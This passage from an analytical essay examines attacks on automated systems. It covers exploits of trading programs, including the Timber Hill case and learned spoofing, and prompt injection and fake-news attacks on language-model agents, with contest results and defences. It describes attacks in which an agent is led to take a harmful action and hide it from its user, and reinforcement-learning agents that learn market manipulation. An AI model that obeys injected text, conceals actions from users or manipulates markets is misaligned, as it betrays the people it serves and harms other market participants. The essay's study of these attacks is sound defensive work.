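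The researchers based the realistic noise level on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that level, none of their strategies made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 trials, including two that they had calculated with perfect knowledge of the market's rules. One of these two bought at a steady rate and then sold at another steady rate. Its expected profit doesn't depend on the noise, and simulations with less noise gave an estimate of about 0.0013 units of money per round trip. The standard deviation at realistic noise is 0.144, so by the formula above, it would take about 75,000 round trips to confirm that the strategy makes a profit.

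When the noise was less than a fifth as large, a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, found a profitable strategy after 500 practice rounds. A statistical method that knew the form of the market's rules but had to estimate the numbers in them did worse, losing money with 500 observations and roughly breaking even with 5,000. So moderate noise doesn't rule out learning, although the set-up made this program's task somewhat easier. Its step-by-step reward favoured buying, and the rules forced it to sell all its shares at the end, so it may not have had to discover much of the buy-then-dump pattern.

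### What the attacker can measure instead

An attacker who faces a particular program can learn from its responses, such as the prices it quotes after a trade, which may be far less noisy than profits. Suppose a program raises its price by 20 basis points whenever somebody buys from it, and that over the same few seconds its price otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 10 basis points. The formula then gives an n below two. It isn't accurate for such small numbers, but a handful of trades would clearly be enough to reveal the pattern.

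The Go adversary had a similar advantage because it could query KataGo's network instead of inferring KataGo's moves from wins and losses. A trader usually can't run a rival's program, but can often trigger responses from it and observe them.

Knowing how the target will respond isn't enough to make money. The attacker must also know which quotes come from the target, but orders on many exchanges are anonymous. The attacker then has to collect the profit before other traders do or the market moves. This is easiest when the target sells shares to the attacker and buys them back at a higher price minutes later.

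Noise also makes the loss harder for the victim to notice. A firm that loses 1 basis point per trade to an exploiter needs the same 15,500 trades to detect the loss. If the exploiter accounts for only a tenth of the firm's trades and the rest break even, the average loss falls to 0.1 basis points, and the firm would need about 1.5 million trades to detect it in its overall results. If the firm knows who its counterparties are, it could detect the loss with far fewer trades by sorting them by counterparty. Otherwise noise favours the attacker, who can study the firm's clean responses while the firm has only noisy profits to examine.

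### Timber Hill

Two Norwegian day traders found an exploit of this kind in 2007, in an automated trading program on the Oslo stock exchange. Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers, ran the program as a market maker. It offered all day to buy shares and to sell the same shares at a slightly higher price, aiming to earn the difference. The fullest account of the case is the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012).

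Peder Veiby, who traded to finance his business studies, and Svend Egil Larsen, a professional day trader, didn't know each other. By watching orders and trades, each noticed that Timber Hill's program moved both its prices after every trade, however few shares had changed hands. They exploited this in three steps:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's normal selling price. The trade confirmation told them that Timber Hill was the seller, and the program raised both its prices.
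2. They bought a few more shares at the new price, which made the program raise its prices again. They repeated this until its buying price was well above what they had paid for the first block.
3. They sold everything back to Timber Hill. The program lowered its prices as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program buys at 99 and sells at 100, and that it raises both prices by 0.5 after each sale and lowers them by 0.5 after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then three lots of ten at 100.5, 101 and 101.5. The program now buys at 101. The trader sells half the shares at 101 and the other half at 100.5, for a profit of about 740 before fees. After the first purchase, the trader needed only 30 more shares to push up the price. The two men also did the reverse, selling a block of shares, lowering the price with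 a series of small sales, and then buying the block back.

Veiby and Larsen chose shares that few other people traded, in Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, so that outsiders rarely disturbed their sequence of trades. They usually finished within minutes. The trades were real and sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 cases and Larsen with 30. Gross gains across these cases totaled 399,442 kroner, an average of about 5,500 kroner per case, or a little over $1,000 at the time. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* cites a police count of more than 2,200 transactions between November 2007 and March 2008.

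The exploit was hard to scale up without attracting attention. The trading pattern repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the exchange, and on 14 March 2008 its head of surveillance halted trading in Odfjell's B shares because the price was swinging so much. Larsen later told the Financial Times, in an article reprinted as AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, that the trouble began when he placed some larger trades.

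An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences and confiscated 270,000 kroner. TradeWinds, a shipping news outlet, reported after the verdict that people elsewhere were celebrating the pair for beating a machine. An appeal court acquitted them in October 2011. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal three to two.

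The majority and the minority of the court agreed that the trades fit the wording of the ban on manipulation. The majority acquitted under an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers hadn't meant to punish. Expert witnesses had testified that the market accepted such trading, and the two men had traded openly and on a small scale, with little potential to harm anyone else. The majority also thought a firm might sensibly choose a cheap program and accept that rational opponents would sometimes profit from its faults. Justice Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, said she reached this result with some doubt.

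Justice Tønder, dissenting, pointed out that a human trader would soon have noticed that this way of setting prices kept losing money. The program couldn't detect this, so the exploit lasted until the people responsible for the program stepped in. He also thought the two men should have reported the fault to the regulator, and he saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price just to profit from it.

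Timber Hill's program resembled a frozen victim because the same trick kept working on it for months. The court's experts thought any rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand what was going on, much as a human Go player sees the ring closing. The two men also profited from a specific weakness in the program, so they didn't have to forecast share prices better than other traders.

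The traders in the Timber Hill case didn't train a model, and the rule they found was so crude that a person could spot it by watching the screen. KataGo's flaw was somewhere in a large neural network, and finding it took a long training run. The Timber Hill case is good evidence that noisy prices don't protect a program with predictable responses, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could find a subtler flaw in a program whose responses vary with hundreds of market conditions.

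### Trained attacks on price forecasts

Several researchers have tried to train attacks on subtler programs, mostly with historical data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) built models that read the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell a share. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether an average of the listed prices would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The attacker could add orders at the ten best buying and selling prices.

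Random orders worth more than $2 million barely affected the models, as one might expect given the messy data they were trained on. Orders chosen by an optimisation procedure did far more damage with far less money, between about $10,000 and $27,000 on average for Ford shares. The table shows how often each model's forecast for Ford was right, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

| Model | No attack | Random orders | Optimised orders |
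| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% |
| Recurrent neural network | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% |

No trader could have carried out these attacks, because they required knowing the model's internal numbers, the correct answer and the whole minute of market data in advance. For a more realistic test, Goldblum and colleagues worked out one fixed sequence of orders using past data and a stand-in model, then tried it on new data and other models. In cases the recurrent network would otherwise have got right, a sequence designed on the feed-forward network made it give the forecast the attacker wanted 40% of the time. The added orders made up less than 1% of the shares on offer.

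The models for Nvidia were much harder to fool. Nvidia's shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford's, and far fewer were traded, so the attacker could adjust the order book only in coarse steps. Thin trading therefore helped the defender here, although it had helped the two Norwegians in their case.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) gave the attacker more power by assuming that a dishonest broker or a hacker could alter the prices a trading program receives. The targets were three neural networks that used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. About two-thirds of their predictions were correct. The researchers used 120 samples of earlier data to calculate a fixed pattern of price changes, averaging about 0.02% of the share price. Adding this pattern made the models predict a rise more than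 90% of the time, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

A pattern designed for one of the three models worked almost as well on the other two, but all three had learned from the same data and shared the code that prepared it. The attack gradually weakened over six weeks and did worst during a week of sharp market falls. Retraining a model on altered data reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90% to around 70%, but also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from almost 70% to just under 60%. Comparing prices from several brokers would be a simpler defence, though small traders might not want to pay for it.

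The attackers in these experiments avoided the problem of noisy profits by learning from the models' forecasts instead. For any stretch of data, they could calculate exactly how a change to the input would change the forecast. Neither experiment measured a profit, and both used recorded market data, so other traders couldn't react. A real attacker would still have to turn a wrong forecast into a trade and profit from it. Even before the attacks, the order-book models were barely better than guessing, so it is unclear how much money any firm would have staked on them.

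### Programs that learn to manipulate the order book

In a simulated market, other traders can react to a learning program, and the program can measure its profits. Researchers usually use these markets to study spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see demand or supply that isn't there. Spoofing is illegal in the United States. An early model, in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof.

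*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a program would discover spoofing without being told to. The market contained about a thousand simulated traders, ten of whom predicted short-term price changes from the balance of orders in the order book. The program's only reward was its trading profit, minus a small fee for each order. It could buy, sell, place a bid slightly below the market price or cancel its orders. After ten simulated days of training, it had learned to hold shares, place large bids that made the price rise, sell at the higher price and cancel the bids.

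A version that couldn't place such bids or cancel orders earned about $400 a day. The unrestricted version averaged $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its bids, and took most of that from the ten traders who relied on the order book. On rare days it lost enormous sums, probably because someone accepted bids it had meant to cancel.

The program learned quickly because its profit was far larger than the noise. Even the restricted version lost money on only 5% of days, which few real traders could match. Byrd had also already checked that spoofing was profitable in this market, and he gave the program a much faster connection to the exchange than its victims had. This is convincing evidence that a profit-seeking program can find a way to manipulate a market when its victims follow a simple fixed rule, but we can learn little from it about how long this would take in a real market.

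Other simulations had similar results. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program that learned to spoof while making its orders look like ordinary market making. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that when Wang and Wellman adapted spoofing in 2020 to evade better and better detectors, it also became less effective at moving prices.

### Fake news for language-model agents

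The newest experiments attack language-model agents, which in this case are language models that use tools to place trades. Some brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts. These agents read news as well as prices, so an attacker can try to influence them with text.

False news moved markets before these agents existed. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked whether a much weaker attacker, who can only post text from an ordinary account, could control a trading agent.

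In one experiment, a simple agent built around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received prices, technical indicators and news for each of 15 American shares and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent treats it as an instruction, changed the agent's decision in 14% of runs. Invented news changed it in 62%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed it every time on all 15 shares.

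In a small test on one share, removing either the named source or the urgent tone from the fake arrest report reduced its success rate from 100% to zero. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines didn't protect the agent, but those headlines were general market news. Wang and Saxena didn't test whether genuine reports contradicting the fake one would help.

The agent's responses had almost no noise. In 150 runs without fake news, its decision never changed. An attacker who could guess its model and instructions could therefore test attacks on a copy and learn a lot from each attempt.

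The attacker could control the agent's trades without knowing whether they would make or lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six shares, giving the agent $10,000 and letting it borrow another $10,000. A single fake headline changed the account's final value by an average of $30 if it pushed the agent to buy and $125 if it pushed the agent to sell, far less than ordinary market movements did. A sustained campaign of good news left the agent $1,309 richer on average, because the shares happened to rise, while sustained bad news cost it $309.

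Using a larger model did not reliably prevent the attacks. In a test of five strong attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every fake report labelled as adversarial, but 46% of the reports succeeded when they appeared as ordinary headlines. None of the six models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the figures may not hold for those.

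Wang and Saxena also summarise two related studies. Rizvani and colleagues altered one day of headlines with lookalike characters and hidden text, which lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. AutoRedTrader, a system that rewrites false news in response to the victim's reactions, succeeded 26.67% of the time on Bitcoin data.

In *TradeTrap* (2025), the attackers rewrote the agent's instructions, which requires access to its operator's system. One attacked agent did consistently worse than an unattacked copy, but it traded about as often as before and concentrated its money to a similar degree. An operator watching for unusual activity might have blamed the losses on bad luck.

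To profit from fake news, an attacker would have to buy before the agents did and sell to them at a higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate that one deceived agent, trading about $16,000 of a thinly traded share, would move the price enough to earn the attacker roughly $10. So to make $10,000, an attacker would need about a thousand agents reading the same feed and enough capital to trade ahead of them.

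## Does a wider choice of actions help the attacker or the defender?

Someone writing fake news to fool a trading agent has far more options than a Go player, who never has more than 362 in a turn. Go's short list of moves makes both attack and defense easier, so it isn't obvious who gains when the list gets longer.

### How the number of possibilities grows

If an attacker has b options at each step and takes n steps, there are b^n possible sequences. The table compares this number for ten moves in Go, ten orders in a hypothetical market where a trader can buy or sell at ten prices in 100 sizes, and ten tokens of text. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and a typical model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

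| Kind of action | Options per step | Possible sequences of ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go moves | 362 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Market orders | 2,000 | 10^33 |
| Tokens of text | 100,000 | 10^50 |

Nobody can try every sequence even in Go, so these totals matter less than they seem to. If a fraction p of all sequences would fool the victim, an attacker who picks sequences at random needs about 1/p attempts to find one that works, however many sequences there are. A thousandfold increase in the number of sequences therefore means more attempts only if a smaller fraction of them would fool the victim.

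Feedback can greatly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. If a trick requires ten exact Go moves in the right order, blind guessing takes around 10^25 attempts, but an attacker who finds out after each guess whether that move was right needs at most 3,620. Most real searches fall between these extremes. For instance, KataGo's attackers got partial feedback even from games they lost.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measured how much a wider search helps when the attacker has good feedback. The attack used gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal numbers and show which small input changes would affect its output most. Testing more candidate changes at each step made the attack more effective, but the benefit levelled off because the attack was already using the gradients to find the parts of the input that mattered.

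The defender has to withstand every sequence, while the attacker needs only one that works. A defender that trained on a billion ten-token attacks, and learned from each to resist a billion similar ones, would still have covered at most 10^18 of the 10^50 possible messages. To defend against text, a model therefore has to learn a general rule, which KataGo failed to do for rings despite plenty of practice. A good rule for text is to follow the user's instructions and treat everything else as information, which is easy to state but hard to get a model to apply every time.

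A wider choice of actions therefore hurts a defender that learns from examples and an attacker that searches blindly, but it hurts an attacker with good feedback much less.

### Which actions a real attacker can take

An attacker can't always produce the input that would fool a model. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalized this difficulty. A malware detector, for example, may turn each program into a list of numbers that record properties such as which permissions the program requests. The possible lists make up the feature space, and the programs make up the problem space. An attacker may be able to calculate a list that the detector would rate as harmless, but then has to write a program that matches the list and still steals passwords. Changing one property of a program also tends to change others, and these unintended changes are known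 as side-effect features.

In Go, there is almost no gap between what the attacker does and what the network receives, because a stone appears in the network's input exactly where the attacker placed it. Elsewhere, an attack has to use changes that the attacker can make in practice. It must still work after the system cleans or compresses the input, and it must look plausible to any person or filter that checks it.

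Markets impose limits of this kind. For example, Nvidia's high share price kept Goldblum and colleagues from making fine adjustments to the order book. Orders also have side effects. Other traders can accept a bid meant only to mislead them, as probably happened to Byrd's simulated spoofer. These limits help the defender, who doesn't have to do anything to impose them.

Under such limits, an attacker can work out which features would fool the model and then look for a real change that produces them. The attacker can also make real changes and see what happens, as the two Norwegian day traders did with Timber Hill's program.

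Researchers have sometimes studied attacks without asking who would carry them out. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that security research on a set of attack rules should describe at least one realistic situation where an attacker would face those rules. Nehemya and colleagues did so by naming a dishonest broker or a hacker as the attacker. But somebody who can alter the prices a trading program receives might have easier ways to steal, so a trading firm can't judge how worried to be from the attack's high success rate.

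Attackers seem to prefer easier methods in practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people from industry, concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients." They could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still described such attacks as impractical against systems that look for break-ins in network traffic. Outsiders can't see those systems' internal numbers and usually can't query them, whereas simple changes made without any knowledge of the model take almost no effort.

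The lack of known cases is only modest evidence, because a successful evasion may leave no trace. According to the study of the production malware detector, an attacker could also run much the same search without gradients, by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. And if simple tricks work, attackers have no reason to train anything like the cyclic adversary. The absence of trained adversaries outside the laboratory may therefore mean that the systems are so easy to beat by hand that attackers don't need them.

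### Why free text favours the attacker

A language-model agent receives its operator's instructions, its user's request and the contents of any email or web page it opens as one stream of text. Labels may mark where each part came from, but the model still has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or web page, and the agent may follow them. Go moves and market bids can't carry instructions in this way. No move can order a Go program to resign, and although a misleading bid can make a trading program overestimate demand, it can't direct the program to send its money elsewhere.

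Text is also free of most of the limits that protect other systems. Anybody can send an email or post a review, almost any wording is allowed, and the text usually reaches the model unchanged. The agent can't refuse to read it, since an agent that buys goods has to read what the sellers write. Defenders can use text too, for instance by planting passages that mislead AI intruders.

Two large public contests have measured how often prompt injection succeeds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants tried to make agents break their developers' rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute.

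| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The 2025 contest allowed both direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's rules, and indirect attacks, where the attacker's text is in material from a third party. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Among attacks that tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, it was 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These averages are calculated differently from the share in the table. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models broke nearly every targeted rule within ten tries. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

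The 2026 contest used only indirect attacks and set a harder task. In each of 41 scenarios, participants wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. The agent then did an ordinary job for its user. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent emails mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the reply revealed the attack.

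Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini in all 37. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its robustness. Attack success rates had a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with scores on a difficult science test, and models with similar scores had very different rates. Dziemian and colleagues think the model's family and training recipe matter more.

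These rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. But participants could not continue the conversation and adapt to the agent's reply.

### Many flaws or one large one?

During the 2026 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This means p in the earlier formula stayed about the same, so attackers weren't running out of openings. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words in a successful attack and score again. The steady success rate therefore doesn't show that a wide space holds an endless supply of flaws.

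Some participants reused their attacks. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This looks a lot like the ring in Go, where many variations of an attack exploit a single large flaw. Such a flaw is easy to find even among a huge number of possible attacks, because so many of them exploit it.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, including the original 13. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The cyclic adversary, by comparison, rarely beat Go programs it had not trained against. Text attacks may transfer better because language models share more weaknesses than Go programs do, or because they don't require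 predicting the victim's next 100 moves. Some of the difference comes from the contest, where participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next.

### Do defences cover the space?

Tests of published defences show the same pattern as Go. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change the text given to the model. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive attack, which searched for wording that worked on the defended model, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People attacking by hand also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

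Other defences did little better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* also argues that making a detector 10% better on a fixed test usually doesn't make it measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. A more promising approach relies on things the attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where each piece of text came from, because rewording a stranger's email doesn't make it a message from the user.

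Researchers know less about agents that browse the web by looking at pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive tests of these agents' defences have been limited in scope. The attacker in the paper's tests tailors a deceptive pop-up and the page behind it to each defence, using up to ten rounds of feedback to refine them.

The newest models resist injection much better than those in the contests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% isn't comparable with Gemini's contest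 score, which was a rate per attempt.

In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that generates malicious instructions, so the model has evidently learned something that applies well beyond individual messages. One would expect a worse result if a defender had to learn each possible attack separately.

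However, the Go defences also looked good against familiar attacks. The internal tests also used GPT-Red, and the Gray Swan attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release. An attacker trained specifically against Astra might do considerably better than either set of results suggests.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The defender can also limit the agent's own options, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, suggest that this might help. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the latter figure fell to 57.1%.

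The settings differ in more than the number of available actions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a wider choice. The 2026 contest didn't show a simple relationship between the range of actions and vulnerability. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called specialised tools, 3.13% against agents that controlled a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as vulnerable when controlling a screen as when calling tools.

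A more dependable benefit of limiting an agent's tools is less damage when an attack succeeds. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them won't pay a fraudulent one, whatever instructions the invoice contains. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. These restrictions make agents less useful, since many people want an agent to pay their invoices.

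### Redirected goals and bad judgement

Prompt injection and the cyclic attack also cause different kinds of failure. Under the cyclic attack, KataGo still played to win, but it wrongly rated its moves as winning. A successful prompt injection gets the agent to pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's, even if its understanding of the situation is otherwise accurate.

An attacker who redirects an agent's goal can potentially use every tool the agent has, including tools unrelated to its current job, while an attacker who corrupts its judgement gains only from the resulting mistakes. Redirection is therefore more dangerous, but also easier to block with fixed rules. For example, a system can refuse to send money to a new account unless the user has asked for it. Bad trades are harder to block this way, because the user asked the agent to trade and it is still trying to make a profit.

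Some attacks could work through either instructions or false information. The assistant in the 2026 contest might hide the deadline email because planted text told it to, or because false information convinced it that the deadline had passed. Sellers' messages in simulated agent marketplaces can also instruct agents or mislead them.

Fake news resembles the cyclic attack more than prompt injection does, because it leaves the agent's goal unchanged and gives the agent false information about the world. It also worked better against Wang and Saxena's simple trading agent. A model that learns to ignore every instruction in a news feed still has to decide which reports are true. Prompt injection succeeds less often against the newest models, which benefits their users, but this is weak evidence of how well those models would resist a convincing false report.

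## Does an exploit survive when the opponent changes?

An exploit only pays while the target keeps its weakness. KataGo stayed the same while researchers attacked it, but an opponent in a market may be non-stationary, meaning that its behaviour changes over time. It can change in four ways:

- Scheduled updates, where a developer releases a newer version, usually to improve the program's ordinary performance.
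- Retraining on recent data, which may include the attacker's own trades.
- Learning during the contest, where the program adjusts after every round.
- Human replacement, where somebody notices the losses and switches the program off or installs another.

A scheduled update happens whether or not anyone is attacking, and it may leave the weakness in place because nobody knew about it. Retraining and learning change the opponent in response to what the attacker does, even if nobody notices the attack. People usually intervene because of losses, so an attacker can delay intervention by taking less.

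### Older and newer versions of KataGo

Because KataGo's old networks are public, Wang and colleagues could test whether an attack on one version worked on another. They compared an early network, a second from about a quarter of the way through training, and the newest at the time. All three had the patch against the pass attack and played without search.

The final cyclic adversary, which trained last against the newest network, did well against that network and the middle one but not against the early one. An adversary from early in the same training run, when it was learning to beat the early network, did poorly against both later networks. Wang and colleagues concluded that different versions of the network have their own weaknesses.

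Updates replace older versions with newer ones, so the early attack's failure is the more encouraging result for a defender. Ordinary training apparently broke that attack without anyone trying to. But the middle network's defeats suggest that the ring weakness lasted through about three-quarters of KataGo's training. This evidence is weak because it covers only three versions. The adversary had also practised against successively later networks before it reached the newest, so that earlier practice may partly explain its wins against the middle one. A cleaner test would train an adversary only against the middle network, then try it on the newest.

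Even after the update aimed at rings, the researchers restored a weaker version of the attack by retraining it with about half the original compute.

### Mapping a pricing program

Many online sellers let software set their prices. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, asked whether a rival could learn how such a program reacts and use that knowledge to profit. They simulated a market in which two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each firm chooses among 25 price levels between 0 and 1. In every round, both firms see the current prices, set new ones and collect their profits.

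The exploited programs were three pricing programs from earlier research, known as TES, KLN and CAL after their designers. All three use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each possible price, given the current prices, and updates it after each round. Each program trained against a similar one. The researchers then stopped it from learning, so that it always responded to the same pair of prices in the same way.

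The attacker starts with no knowledge of the victim and proceeds in three steps:

1. It varies its own price and records the victim's responses. There are 625 possible pairs of prices, and the attacker keeps heading for the nearest pair it hasn't yet seen.
2. It turns these records into a map. From any pair, the victim's next price is known and the attacker can choose any of 25 prices for itself, so 25 routes lead onward.
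3. It finds the loop of prices with the highest average profit, steers the market there and repeats the loop.

If C is a loop and r(v) is the attacker's profit at the pair of prices v, the attacker maximises:

(1 / number of pairs in C) × the sum of r(v) over all pairs v in C

A standard algorithm finds the best loop exactly. As long as the victim doesn't change, no other strategy earns more in the long run from the prices the attacker can reach. In Go, researchers could find only a lower bound on how well the best attack would do.

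The table gives average profits per round, with the victim's first and the attacker's second. In the column for two copies, the second figure is the other copy's profit.

| Victim | Two copies | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit | Attacker keeps victim's profit stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TES | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.600 | 0.300 / 0.300 | 0.000 / 0.600 |
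| KLN | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.000 / 0.243 | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.062 / 0.186 |
| CAL | 0.278 / 0.233 | 0.229 / 0.363 | 0.255 / 0.255 | 0.242 / 0.360 |

Results vary partly because the simulated customers differ. In the TES market, everyone buys from the cheaper seller. Buyers in the KLN market do too, but fewer people buy when prices are high. Customers in the CAL market care about things other than price, so the more expensive seller keeps some of them.

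The attacker beat TES by leading it to charge a high price and then charging slightly less. TES had earned almost nothing against a copy of itself, so nearly all of the attacker's 0.600 came from customers. CAL earned 0.049 less against the attacker than against a copy of itself, while the attacker earned 0.130 more than the copy had. In a zero-sum game like Go, an attacker can gain only what the victim loses, but here customers paid for much of the gain.

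The full map took at most 1,753 rounds for TES, 1,464 for KLN and 1,562 for CAL. The attacker often found a good loop sooner. It needed 420 rounds against TES, 438 against KLN and 1,451 against CAL to be sure of having the best loop for joint profit from any starting prices. The victims had trained for much longer, from 20,000 rounds for TES to 10 million for KLN.

### What happens when the victim retrains

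Rocher and colleagues also let the victim retrain against the attacker, then let the attacker map the victim again, and repeated this for ten steps. In the KLN market, whichever side had learned last earned all the profit. The attacker first earned 0.24 and KLN earned nothing. After KLN retrained, it earned 0.25 and the attacker earned nothing. The attacker earned 0.25 after mapping KLN again, but its profit had dropped to 0.08 by the last step. Retraining raised CAL's profit from 0.23 to 0.36, and it fell to 0.24 when the attacker mapped CAL again. TES and its attacker soon drove each other's profits to about zero. These figures exclude what each side earned or lost while learning.

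An attacker may earn more by giving the victim's owner no reason to intervene. When the attacker maximised joint profit, TES's earnings rose from almost nothing to 0.300, and few owners would switch off a program whose earnings had risen like that. The method added little against the other two victims, because pairs of copies already earned about the same joint profit.

In the last column of the table, the attacker maximised its own profit while keeping the victim's within 0.04 of its earlier level. Against CAL, this limit barely reduced the attacker's profit. KLN's profit fell by about a third, which a real owner might well notice. Rocher and colleagues expect equal profits to last longer, since the victim could otherwise see that its rival was earning far more.

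In the simulation, the same prices always brought the same sales, which made mapping easier than it would be in a real market. Random demand wouldn't hide the victim's price changes, but it would make each loop's profit harder to estimate. A bigger obstacle is that a real program may also react to its stock, the season or other sellers, so it could respond differently to the same pair of prices. The attack still worked with three firms, which have 15,625 possible combinations of prices, but ten firms would have about 10^14.

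*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning. Rocher and colleagues think simpler programs are vulnerable too. In 2011, two automated sellers on Amazon pushed the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, above $23 million. One of them always charged 1.270589 times the other's price, a rule a rival could work out from a few observations.

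A more recent experiment confirms that frozen pricing programs can be exploited, though by a smaller margin. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs on a version of the CAL market with 15 prices. For each program, they calculated the best possible response to its frozen partner. Switching to that response raised long-run profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 93.7%. In five pairs trained to a stricter standard, the average gain was 10.4%.

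Simple probing would have missed most of these opportunities. In 92% of pairs, a program that cut its price for one round and then returned to its old strategy lost money, because its partner cut prices too. The profitable strategies accounted for the partner's reactions several moves ahead.

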